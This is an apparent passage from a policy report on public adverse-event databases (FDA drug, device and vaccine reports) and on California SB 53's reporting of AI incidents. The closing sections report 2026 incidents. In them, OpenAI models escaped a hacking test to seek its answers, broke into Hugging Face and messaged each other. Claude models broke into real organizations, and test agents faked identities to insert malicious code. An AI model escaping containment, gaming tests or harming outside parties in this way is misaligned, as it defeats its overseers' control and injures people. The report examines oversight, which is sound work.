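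Daily publication removes only the part of the delay that the FDA controls. Manufacturers filed more than 400,000 device reports over six months late, according to a study described in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Reports were late 22.4 percent of the time for the riskiest class of device and 6.9 percent for the safest, so the public tends to wait longest for news of the most dangerous devices.

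Faster release brings drug reports closer to Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn of an event at almost the same time. But it probably makes little political difference, because nobody notices one new entry among millions. The important delay is between the first reports and the day someone adds them up.

### How researchers find a signal

A thousand reports about a drug mean little without a comparison. Widely used drugs attract many reports, and so do new ones. Researchers therefore ask whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. They sort every report in the database into a table with two rows and two columns. In this invented example, the database holds a million reports and the event is fainting:

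| | Reports that name fainting | Reports that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 997,000 | 999,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.04 ÷ 0.002002 ≈ 20.0

Fainting appears in 4 percent of reports on this drug and about 0.2 percent of reports on all other drugs, a roughly 20-fold difference.

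The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead, meaning the number of reports that name fainting divided by the number that do not:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (40 × 997,000) ÷ (960 × 2,000) ≈ 20.8

Dividing by all reports or by only those without fainting gives similar results, because fainting is uncommon in both rows.

Small numbers can produce a large ratio by luck, so researchers also calculate a range of uncertainty. For the ROR the usual 95 percent interval is

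exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here that gives an interval of about 15 to 29. If the drug had only 100 reports, four of them mentioning fainting, the ROR would still be 20.8, but the interval would widen to about 8 to 57. A common rule is to count a signal when there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1.

Neither ratio is a rate of harm. The 4 percent is a share of reports, and the table doesn't count people who took the drug and felt fine. Forty cases of fainting would be one in 250 if 10,000 people took the drug and one in 250,000 if 10 million did, but the table would look the same. The true number of cases is also unknown, because most people who faint never file a report.

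Both ratios can change while the drug's danger stays constant. If a television program about the drug prompts 40 more people to report that they fainted, the PRR rises from 20 to about 38. If 3,000 users instead report nausea, the PRR for fainting drops to 5, because fainting now makes up a smaller share of the drug's reports.

Even specialists make mistakes here. In *A real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of FDA adverse event reporting system database*, Wu, Wei and Zhang (2023) applied both ratios to 21,213 reports about upadacitinib, an arthritis drug, and found 182 signals. Because 70 percent of the patients in the reports were female, they also conclude in the abstract that women were at higher risk. That does not follow, because rheumatoid arthritis is much more common in women, so most of the people taking the drug may well be women too.

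The number of signals is a political problem as well as a statistical one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab*, found 294 signals in 10,963 reports on just one dosage of a drug that cancer doctors prescribe. Pharmacists may get useful questions from such a list, but legislators can't act on it until someone picks out the one or two signals that matter and explains why.

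### The FDA's own list of signals

Congress requires the FDA to do some of the screening itself. A 2007 law required it to screen the drug database every two weeks and publish any potential signal of a serious risk each quarter. In 2016 Congress dropped the two-week schedule and required the FDA to publish its criteria for listing a signal.

According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a listing means that FDA staff have found a possible signal and are evaluating it, not that the drug has the risk. The FDA may later decide that no action is necessary, or it may change the drug's label, require a plan to manage the risk, ask for more data, or take the drug off the market. Each entry is a single row naming the product, the possible risk and the current status. For example, the FDA listed a possible drug interaction involving everolimus, a cancer and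 transplant drug, for the second quarter of 2022 and was still evaluating it in February 2023.

Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed up every signal the FDA had listed from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved 68.5 percent of the 603 signals by December 2021 (HealthDay, 2022). Of the resolved signals, 78 percent led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label, so a little over half of all the signals led to action.

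FDA staff find the signal in the reports before they put it on the public list, and they would presumably have changed most of those labels if the list had never existed. The study measures what the FDA does with its own data, so it gives good reason to collect reports but almost no evidence about whether publishing them has an effect.

The researchers also checked whether other public evidence supported the FDA's decisions on signals listed in 2014 and 2015. Published studies supported only about a third of the actions, and none had support from public assessments by the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's system for testing safety questions in insurance claims and medical records. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the researchers said the FDA may be relying on evidence it does not publish, or may need to evaluate signals more thoroughly before acting. Outsiders who have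 the database and the quarterly list can often see that the FDA acted but not why.

### Chantix and the pilots

The clearest case of published drug reports leading to an official order came in May 2008 and involved Chantix, Pfizer's brand name for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. The FAA had approved it for pilots the previous summer.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that advises hospitals on medication errors, had begun tracking the FDA's quarterly releases for serious harms that pre-approval tests had missed. By the end of 2006, Chantix was one of 35 drugs with 100 or more reports of serious harm in a quarter. By mid-2007 it ranked third, and in the last quarter of 2007 it ranked first, with 988 reports. ISMP found 173 accidents with injuries among the Chantix reports, including 77 falls and 28 traffic accidents. It published its analysis on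 May 21, 2008, and warned about people operating aircraft, trains and buses.

The FAA banned the drug for pilots and air traffic controllers that same day, and its spokesman said the study had prompted the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA bans anti-smoking drug*. Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Bans Chantix Anti-Smoking Aid for Pilots, Controllers* (2008) reported that about 150 pilots and 30 controllers were known to be taking it. A Pharmacy Times columnist suspected in *The Erosion of the Patient–Provider Relationship* (2008) that the FAA was reacting to a day of newspaper articles about the study, but that is less likely given that the Los Angeles Times puts the study and the ban on the same Wednesday. Either way, the FAA was responding to ISMP's work.

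The ban passes the agenda-setting test, at least on timing, because earlier warnings about Chantix had not led the FAA to act. The FDA had already issued a public warning about the drug's psychiatric effects and had updated its advice only five days before the ban. It had also warned that the drug might impair driving. Wolfe (2008) recalled in *New Study Highlights Dangers of Anti-Smoking Drug Chantix* that the campaign group Public Citizen had told readers in September 2007 to avoid the drug.

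Anyone, including the FAA, could have downloaded the same reports, but ISMP picked out the accidents from among mostly psychiatric complaints and connected them to people in particular jobs. Thomas Moore, who led the research, said his group would not have written the report about psychiatric effects alone, because the FDA had already warned about those. The aviation warning also reached an agency that could act on it immediately and at little cost. A month later the U.S. Coast Guard's *Chantix Medical Advisory for Merchant Mariners* (2008) repeated ISMP's warning to ships' crews. Transport Canada left the decision to its doctors, who assess pilots individually.

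It is harder to judge whether the order was right. More than 3.5 million Americans had used Chantix by then, and 28 traffic accidents among so many people could easily be coincidence. The FDA agreed that the findings were a signal but said they needed "further investigation and confirmation". Pfizer replied that the raw reports often lacked the detail to prove cause and effect. But the FAA did not need proof, because even a modest chance that the drug makes a pilot pass out justifies keeping 180 people off one quit-smoking drug.

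The drug's later history shows that the database can understate or overstate a drug's harms. In July 2010 the FDA learned that Pfizer had failed to submit 26,000 reports properly, including 150 of completed suicides, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Chantix Citizen Petition*. The public count in 2008 had therefore been too low. But in 2016 a randomized trial with about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects, and the FDA removed the prominent warning it had added to the label in 2009. The trial was not designed to determine whether the drug caused accidents.

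The petitioners said safety concerns had contributed to a 73 percent fall in patients' exposure to Chantix after 2008. If the trial's findings are correct, some people probably kept smoking because they feared a psychiatric risk that was smaller than it seemed.

### The device reports the public could not see

The first big journalistic use of the device reports was the Implant Files, a November 2018 project of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). More than 250 journalists in 36 countries counted over 1.7 million injuries and nearly 83,000 deaths reported to the FDA between 2008 and 2017 with a suspected link to a device (Kenner 2026, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*).

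Those totals count suspected cases and have all the faults of the underlying reports. They still gave the project its headline figure and readers a sense of scale. The rest came from reporting, including the patients' stories that journalists presented with the totals. The day after publication, the FDA announced plans to tighten its main route for clearing devices, which lets a manufacturer sell a product that is similar enough to an older one. The agency is very unlikely to have drafted those plans in a day. Journalists had been questioning it for months, so they may have influenced the timing, but the plans could also have been under way already.

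A second investigation a few months later, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019), had a more definite result. It showed that the FDA had kept reports out of its public database, MAUDE. This explained why Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who saw a surgical stapler lock up during an appendix operation, had found no similar failures when he searched there. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

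In the late 1990s the FDA began letting some manufacturers file "alternative summary reports". A company sent the agency a spreadsheet every few months instead of submitting each malfunction or injury for publication. The FDA allowed this because about 15 staff members were reading thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, which a former official called "mind-numbing" work. Spreadsheets also made it easier to spot a spike in a familiar problem. The FDA published the list of exempt devices at first, but later stopped. By 2019 even a former FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, had never heard of the program.

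The hidden database had grown to cover about 100 kinds of device and had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the public could find 84 reports of injury or malfunction in MAUDE, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Most surgeons who consulted MAUDE would have concluded that staplers almost never failed. A public database with a gap like this is worse than none, because people who check it are wrongly reassured.

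Other exemptions let manufacturers combine many reports into one public entry, so counting entries would understate the total. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet, visible only to the FDA, that listed as many as 1,175 injuries. The maker of a surgical robot did the same with about 1,400. Deaths generally had to stay in MAUDE, but the FDA let the makers of some heart devices report hundreds of deaths in a single filing.

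Soon after the article, the FDA began a review of stapler safety. It formally ended the program in June 2019 and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports. In October 2021 it reclassified surgical staplers to give itself more oversight. The FDA seems unlikely to have released the reports when it did without the article. The journalists had spent months filing records requests, and had been told that one would take an estimated 22 months. They did the investigating, and their strongest evidence was the difference between the public count and the real one.

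A change in reporting rules can make such a database misleading as an indicator. When Medtronic's exemption ended, its public reports on surgical staples (not staplers) rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. A researcher who didn't know about the exemption would have read this as an elevenfold increase in failures. Because the reporting rule had changed, nobody can tell from the totals whether the staples had changed too.

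In 2013 Makary, then a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, called the reporting of injuries from surgical robots "haphazard". In 2026, as FDA commissioner, he launched AEMS in the name of "radical transparency".

Yet summary reporting did not stop. As Kenner reported, a November 2026 study in *The BMJ* found that the FDA had continued it through exemptions that it never made public. Of the summary reports, 57 percent described an event "without identified device or use problem", and 38 percent gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. Eleven percent were filed as single events but covered several, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The FDA acknowledges in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that it sometimes grants exemptions, but readers could not know which products' totals to distrust.

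The database's categories can also hide problems. The FDA had authorized 950 devices with AI functions by August 2024, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well MAUDE captures the particular faults of such devices. In a count from openFDA, the agency's data service, the most common problem term in device reports is "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". That term could cover both an AI system that misread a scan and a faulty blood sugar meter, and it does not show whether the errors mostly affect one group of patients. If an AI system is only slightly less accurate for one group, the doctor using it may never notice an error to report.

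Some people read the device reports every month for a living. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager, runs Device Events, a website that makes them easier to search. The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service, was still publishing a monthly digest in the summer of 2026, which only paying subscribers could read (*Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data*, 2026). At least some of these regular intermediaries work for paying customers, so a pattern that interests an investor or a hospital's purchasing department can circulate for a long time before it reaches a legislator.

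### Raw vaccine reports

Vaccine reports are the FDA's most widely misused data. Anyone can submit a report to VAERS, which publishes the narratives. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA also required vaccine providers to report any death after vaccination, whatever the apparent cause. That rule made sense for catching rare side effects, but it guaranteed many reports of coincidental deaths. If ten million people with an ordinary death rate of 1 percent a year are vaccinated, about 1,900 of them will die within the following week even if the vaccine is harmless.

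Opponents of the vaccines presented the count of such reports as a death toll. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting Covid-19 vaccines, or about 30 a day. The number of reports was real, but viewers heard nothing about how many of those people would have died anyway, and no one can determine that from the reports alone.

The same system has worked well when used carefully. In 1999 VAERS received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. The CDC suspended its recommendation of the vaccine, further studies confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew it within months. In April 2021 the FDA and CDC recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million doses. In both cases government scientists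 noticed a few reports of a very unusual condition and investigated. Publication of the raw reports played little part, because the scientists already had access to them.

In 2025 the officials in charge of vaccine safety began to draw contested conclusions from VAERS themselves. That November Vinay Prasad, the head of vaccine regulation at the FDA, told staff in a memo that Covid-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 children, based on a staff review of 96 deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024. He also announced stricter requirements for approving vaccines. Twelve former FDA commissioners objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, partly because Prasad did not explain in the memo how the reviewers had reached their conclusion.

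The reviewers went beyond Carlson's kind of counting by examining individual cases, and they may have had medical records that the public did not. But deciding that a vaccine killed a particular child requires ruling out other causes, and the memo gave outsiders no way to check whether the reviewers had done so. People could read the raw reports in VAERS and Prasad's conclusion, but the FDA did not publish anything that might have connected the two.

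The reports helped set an agenda here because Prasad used them to justify new rules, but his staff would have had full access to them even without publication. The memo fits Birkland's observation that agencies use numbers to advance ideas they already prefer, since Prasad had criticized Covid-19 vaccine policy for years before joining the FDA. In March 2026 the agency added the VAERS reports to AEMS, where the public can search them alongside reports on drugs. It did not add the case reviews behind the claim of 10 deaths, which critics would have needed to test that claim.

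## What will California's annual report on AI incidents contain?

California's SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to write a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents, the law's term for the AI incidents that developers must report. The report won't name the companies involved, and the state will withhold the individual incident reports. By comparison, the FDA publishes individual reports on medical devices that leave out the patient's identity but name the manufacturer. California's first report is due on January 1, 2027. It may be very short because few incidents meet the law's definition. The total for 2026 could be zero, even though AI agents broke into outside companies' systems that year.

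### Who has to report, and how fast

Frontier developers must report incidents. According to a September bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of the law's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but smaller ones must also report incidents.

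A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES, under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code (reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority could be the police, for example, rather than Cal OES. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which most naturally means that the developer must still report to Cal OES afterwards. If telling the police were enough, the most urgent incidents could be missing from the annual total.

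Under SB 53, the reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a frontier model. The form need not include the cause, the number of people hurt or what the developer has done to fix the problem. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. The state's record may therefore contain only what the developer understood and chose to write down in the first two weeks.

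Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The annual report could miss the invented leak at the water plant. If Halden had built its agent on a model bought from a larger AI company, Halden would not be a frontier developer and would not have to report anything. The larger company would have to report a qualifying incident it discovered, but it might not find the leak, because the logs are on Halden's computers. In that case, the leak would enter the total only if somebody at Halden or the plant reported it through the public portal and Cal OES decided to read the report.

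*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises the same problem with New York's law. It argues that reporting should cover every firm in a model's deployment chain, because developers often cannot see what happens to a model after they release it for anyone to download.

### Which incidents count

SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The table compares the final definition with the broader draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analyzed in July 2025.

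| Incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration | Always counts | Counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Threshold of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
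| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always counts | Counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk must also arise in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Finally, it could evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

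The drop from 100 people to 50 made the definition wider, but the other changes made it much narrower. The committee listed these narrowing changes among the concessions to the bill's opponents, and said that certain categories now covered only incidents that "actually result in harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that such clauses determine whether a developer has to report an event before any harm occurs. Deception is the one kind of near miss that still counts. The FDA's rules for medical devices cover near misses much more broadly.

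The break-ins of 2026 fit this definition poorly. Nobody is known to have been hurt in them, and Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that none has clearly met it. The best argument for including them is the deception clause. An agent that escapes from a test environment has got around its developer's controls, but it may not have deceived anyone, and a developer could deny that the escape made a disaster with 50 deaths materially more likely. Under the July draft, the damage to a hacked company might have been enough for a break-in to qualify.

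A count of zero incidents could therefore be correct and still mislead. Unless Cal OES explains how much the definition leaves out, a legislator who reads that California had no critical safety incidents in 2026 could make the same kind of mistake as a surgeon who trusted the FDA's public count of stapler failures.

### From a confidential report to a public total

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request state documents. A journalist who suspects that the annual total includes a particular incident therefore cannot use the act to obtain the report on it.

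The annual report covers the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its previous report, so its total can differ from the number that developers reported and the number that occurred. SB 53 sets no deadline for a review and does not define what one involves. If Cal OES left six reports unreviewed at the end of one year and reviewed them the next, the first year's total would be six too low and the second year's six too high. A rise from two incidents to eight might therefore only mean that staff had cleared a backlog.

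The law also leaves the contents almost entirely to Cal OES, which could arguably comply with a single sentence stating that it had reviewed five critical safety incidents. It could also use the information on the reporting form to give the number of incidents in each month, the number under each part of the definition, and the share that involved a developer's internal use of a model. It could summarize the plain statements without names. These choices affect the report's usefulness as an indicator, since legislators can follow a trend only if Cal OES counts the same things each year.

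Cal OES must leave out of the report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from releasing. A cautious official could use these exclusions to remove nearly everything except the number of incidents, especially since SB 53 covers so few firms that one detail might identify a company. Developers that redact the safety documents they have to publish must describe what kind of material they removed and why, but the section on the annual report doesn't require this of Cal OES, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

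The report will be public. SB 53 only mentions sending it to the Legislature and the Governor, but it also requires Cal OES to comply with section 9795 of the Government Code. Under that section, state agencies must post their reports to the Legislature on their websites (Public.Law, *Government Code section 9795*).

The same section could affect how many legislators read the report. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, agencies must send every member of the relevant house a summary, but members receive the full report only if they ask for it. More legislators will therefore probably see what is in the summary than what is only in the full report. The report will also compete with others for legislators' attention. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists nine reports for 2025, on subjects that include earthquake warnings and the 911 system.

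As of August 2026, no incident report had appeared on that page or in the state's register of required reports. The register entry, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates of January 1, 2027, and every January 1 for years afterwards. Because there is no earlier report, the first should cover every incident that Cal OES has reviewed since the law took effect in 2026.

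### A wait of weeks or a year

How long the public waits depends heavily on when Cal OES finishes its review. In this hypothetical example, two developers discover incidents on December 8, 2026, both obey the law, and Cal OES publishes its report on the due date, counting every review it has finished by then.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to Cal OES | December 10, 2026 | December 23, 2026 |
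| Cal OES finishes its review | December 18, 2026 | January 5, 2027 |
| Incident enters the total published on | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Wait after discovery | 24 days | 389 days |

Developer B took the full 15 days, which helped push its incident into the next report. A company that wants to keep a December incident out of the January total has a reason to do the same. Cal OES could also delay reporting both incidents until 2028 if it stopped counting in mid-November to leave time for writing.

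If Cal OES finishes its reviews at an even pace through the year, the average wait between review and publication will be about six months. The NTSB takes at least as long to release its dockets, but a docket gives people a whole file of evidence, while the annual report would only include Developer B's incident in a total.

A report may also come long after the incident, because a developer's 15 days to report it start when the developer discovers it. After OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems in the summer of 2026, other developers went back and found similar incidents that they had not noticed or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang.

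### The private route to lawmakers

Legislators may learn about an incident long before the annual report. SB 53 allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to send individual incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but they can still send the report. The annual report must leave out any information that would compromise any of these. A committee could therefore read a full account of an incident, including the company's name, that the public will never see. Congressional committees have a similar privilege with the NTSB.

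This route is faster than the annual report and keeps all the detail, so it may well have more influence on legislation. It would also make the annual report's influence hard to measure, because outsiders might credit the report with a bill that a confidential account had prompted.

But the route works only if officials choose to use it. The section gives legislators no right to demand the reports, and a legislator who has never heard of an incident is unlikely to ask about it. Advocacy groups also cannot campaign on a report they have not seen. The annual total could help a little, because a committee chair who read that two incidents had caused injuries would know that Cal OES held two reports worth asking for.

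The Legislature seems to have written the reporting rules with officials in mind. A general finding in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is that mandatory reporting by developers should inform both government and the public, but the finding on critical safety incidents mentions only the government's need to monitor, assess and respond to them.

Another provision could keep some incidents out of the annual report. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply with the federal standard instead, even if it does not involve reporting to California. If a developer reported an incident only to the federal government, Cal OES might never receive the report or include the incident in its annual total. No federal standard is an obvious candidate for designation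 yet, since Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts.

### How the clause changed in 2025

The idea of collecting incident reports came from the June 2025 expert report by Bommasani and colleagues. Their proposed system followed examples from health care and transportation. Reporting would be mandatory for developers, according to Mondaq's *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance*. Users could also submit reports.

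Until July 2025, SB 53 was a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then amended it to require transparency from the largest AI companies, and credited the expert group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The amended bill would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days, but it did not yet provide for an annual report.

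A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed in its July analysis that the Attorney General publish an annual, anonymized summary of all incident and whistleblower reports. The committee presented this as part of a package that drew further on the expert report and also added the 24-hour deadline for imminent threats and a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

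By September the Legislature had amended the bill to move incident reports to Cal OES and split the annual summary in two, leaving the part on whistleblowers with the Attorney General. Cal OES would "submit" its report to the Legislature and the Governor instead of publishing it, and the report would cover the incidents Cal OES had reviewed instead of all reports. The bill now also barred Cal OES from including sensitive information.

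The change from "publish" to "submit" makes little difference because the Government Code requires publication anyway. The narrower definition of an incident probably keeps more information from the public, since the total will leave out any incident that developers did not have to report, however Cal OES words the report.

Under the July draft, large developers would have had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they were using internally. The final law instead has them send summaries to Cal OES, normally every three months, and keeps the summaries confidential. The Legislature also dropped the audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

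### The Attorney General's report on whistleblowers

The Attorney General's report is also due every year from January 1, 2027. It will contain anonymized and aggregated information about reports from "covered employees", the people at a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The July draft of the bill also protected contractors, but the September version did not. Like incident reports, the employees' individual reports are exempt from the Public Records Act.

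To warn the Attorney General, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Nobody has to have been hurt, so an engineer who thought an escaped agent had nearly caused a disaster could warn the Attorney General even if the company decided it did not have to tell Cal OES.

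This could make the whistleblower total more revealing than the incident count. If Cal OES counted no incidents and the Attorney General counted seven warnings, legislators would have good reason to ask what the employees had seen. They would still learn little from the number about how serious the danger was, because some warnings may be mistaken and several employees may report the same thing.

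The Department of Technology must send legislators another report by January 1, advising whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It could recommend covering more companies. But the September committee analysis does not list "critical safety incident" among the definitions the department must review, so that definition, the narrowest part of the law, has no scheduled reassessment.

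### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definitions of an incident as essentially the same as California's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* contrasts New York's final definition with an earlier version tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Under the final definition, a single injury can be enough if it results from a loss of control.

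The shared definition limits what any of the three states can tell the public. Even if New York published every report it received, in full and with names, those reports would not cover an agent that broke into a company's network without hurting anyone. Developers do not have to report such an incident, so the shorter deadline does not help.

New York has assigned a new office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang doubt that the information will be reliable, because there are no agreed standards for reporting or analyzing AI incidents. They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The lack of standards would make totals from different states hard to compare. If New York counted four incidents in a year and California two, the difference might come from different interpretations of the same words. Adding the states' totals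 together could also count the same incident more than once, since a developer may have to report it to all three states.

### Proposals to widen reporting

Two sets of recommendations appeared in November 2026, a few weeks before the first annual report was due. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said California would need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Michael Chen, a co-author, has since moved to Cal OES, so the office should be familiar with the argument.

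On November 18, the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations that Newsom had ordered in September. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified plans for containing their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state cannot shut down a dangerous system that it does not know about, so it would need to use incident reports within hours or days, and a yearly total would not help with that.

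Newsom presented the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

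On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had proposed the annual summary in 2025, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of the previous summer. Developers would have to report to the government within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

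Bauer-Kahan objects that most of what people know about those incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. But the bill's summary mostly covers what developers must tell the government, and mentions no change to the anonymous annual report. The public might benefit from a new power for Cal OES to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to "disclose information relevant to one". If that includes disclosure to the public, Californians could learn about a dangerous incident while it was still going on, but it may only mean disclosure to Cal OES, in which case they would still have to wait for the annual total.

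The first annual report could become evidence in the debate over AB 1, though it cannot have prompted the bill, which came before it. If the report gives a total of zero, opponents could cite it to argue that there is no problem to solve. Bauer-Kahan could answer that the law's definition is wrong if no incidents were counted in such a year. That would probably be the stronger argument, because the companies have already published accounts of what happened.

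A wider definition would take time to affect the totals. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless lawmakers passed it as an urgency measure. The report due that day would still mostly reflect the old definition, and the first full year under the new one would appear in the January 2029 report. The total would probably jump because of the new definition alone, as the number of Medtronic's public reports did when its exemption ended.

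## Which AI incidents moved California in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the public learned of a series of similar AI incidents within about seven weeks. The victim of one break-in announced it, two developers disclosed what their own models had done, a British government institute described what had happened in its tests, and outside researchers and reporters exposed an incident that a developer had kept quiet. SB 53's confidential channel had been open since January, but there is no public sign that anyone used it for any of these incidents. The incidents therefore allow a rough comparison of which channels reached California's lawmakers and governor.

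### Three disclosures in two weeks

On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The break-in lasted from July 9 to July 13. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model had powered the agent, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Four days after the announcement, reporters still could not name the model's developer, as in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

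OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. They had escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI had linked its models to the break-in only the day before. But in late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

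Officials reacted quickly once they had a specific company to contact. By August 6, a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

OpenAI's statement also led Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations, the earliest in April. It published the cases on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* reported that Anthropic declined to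 name the organizations.

If OpenAI had told only a state office, Anthropic would have had no reason to start its search that week, and the break-ins might have stayed unknown even to the victims. A drawback of confidential reporting is that it can leave other incidents undiscovered, and therefore missing from any count.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in its tests had acted against real people online. One had invented several identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* reported that the institute named both developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The incident had begun on July 26, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, so the institute published an account naming the developers within nine days.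 It had an easier task than Cal OES would, because it was describing its own tests and did not depend on a company's report.

### The August 10 hearing

On August 10, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity, 20 days after OpenAI's public disclosure and 11 days after Anthropic's. Their background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), relies on OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's statement and a Politico article for its account of the incidents, and cites no report to the state.

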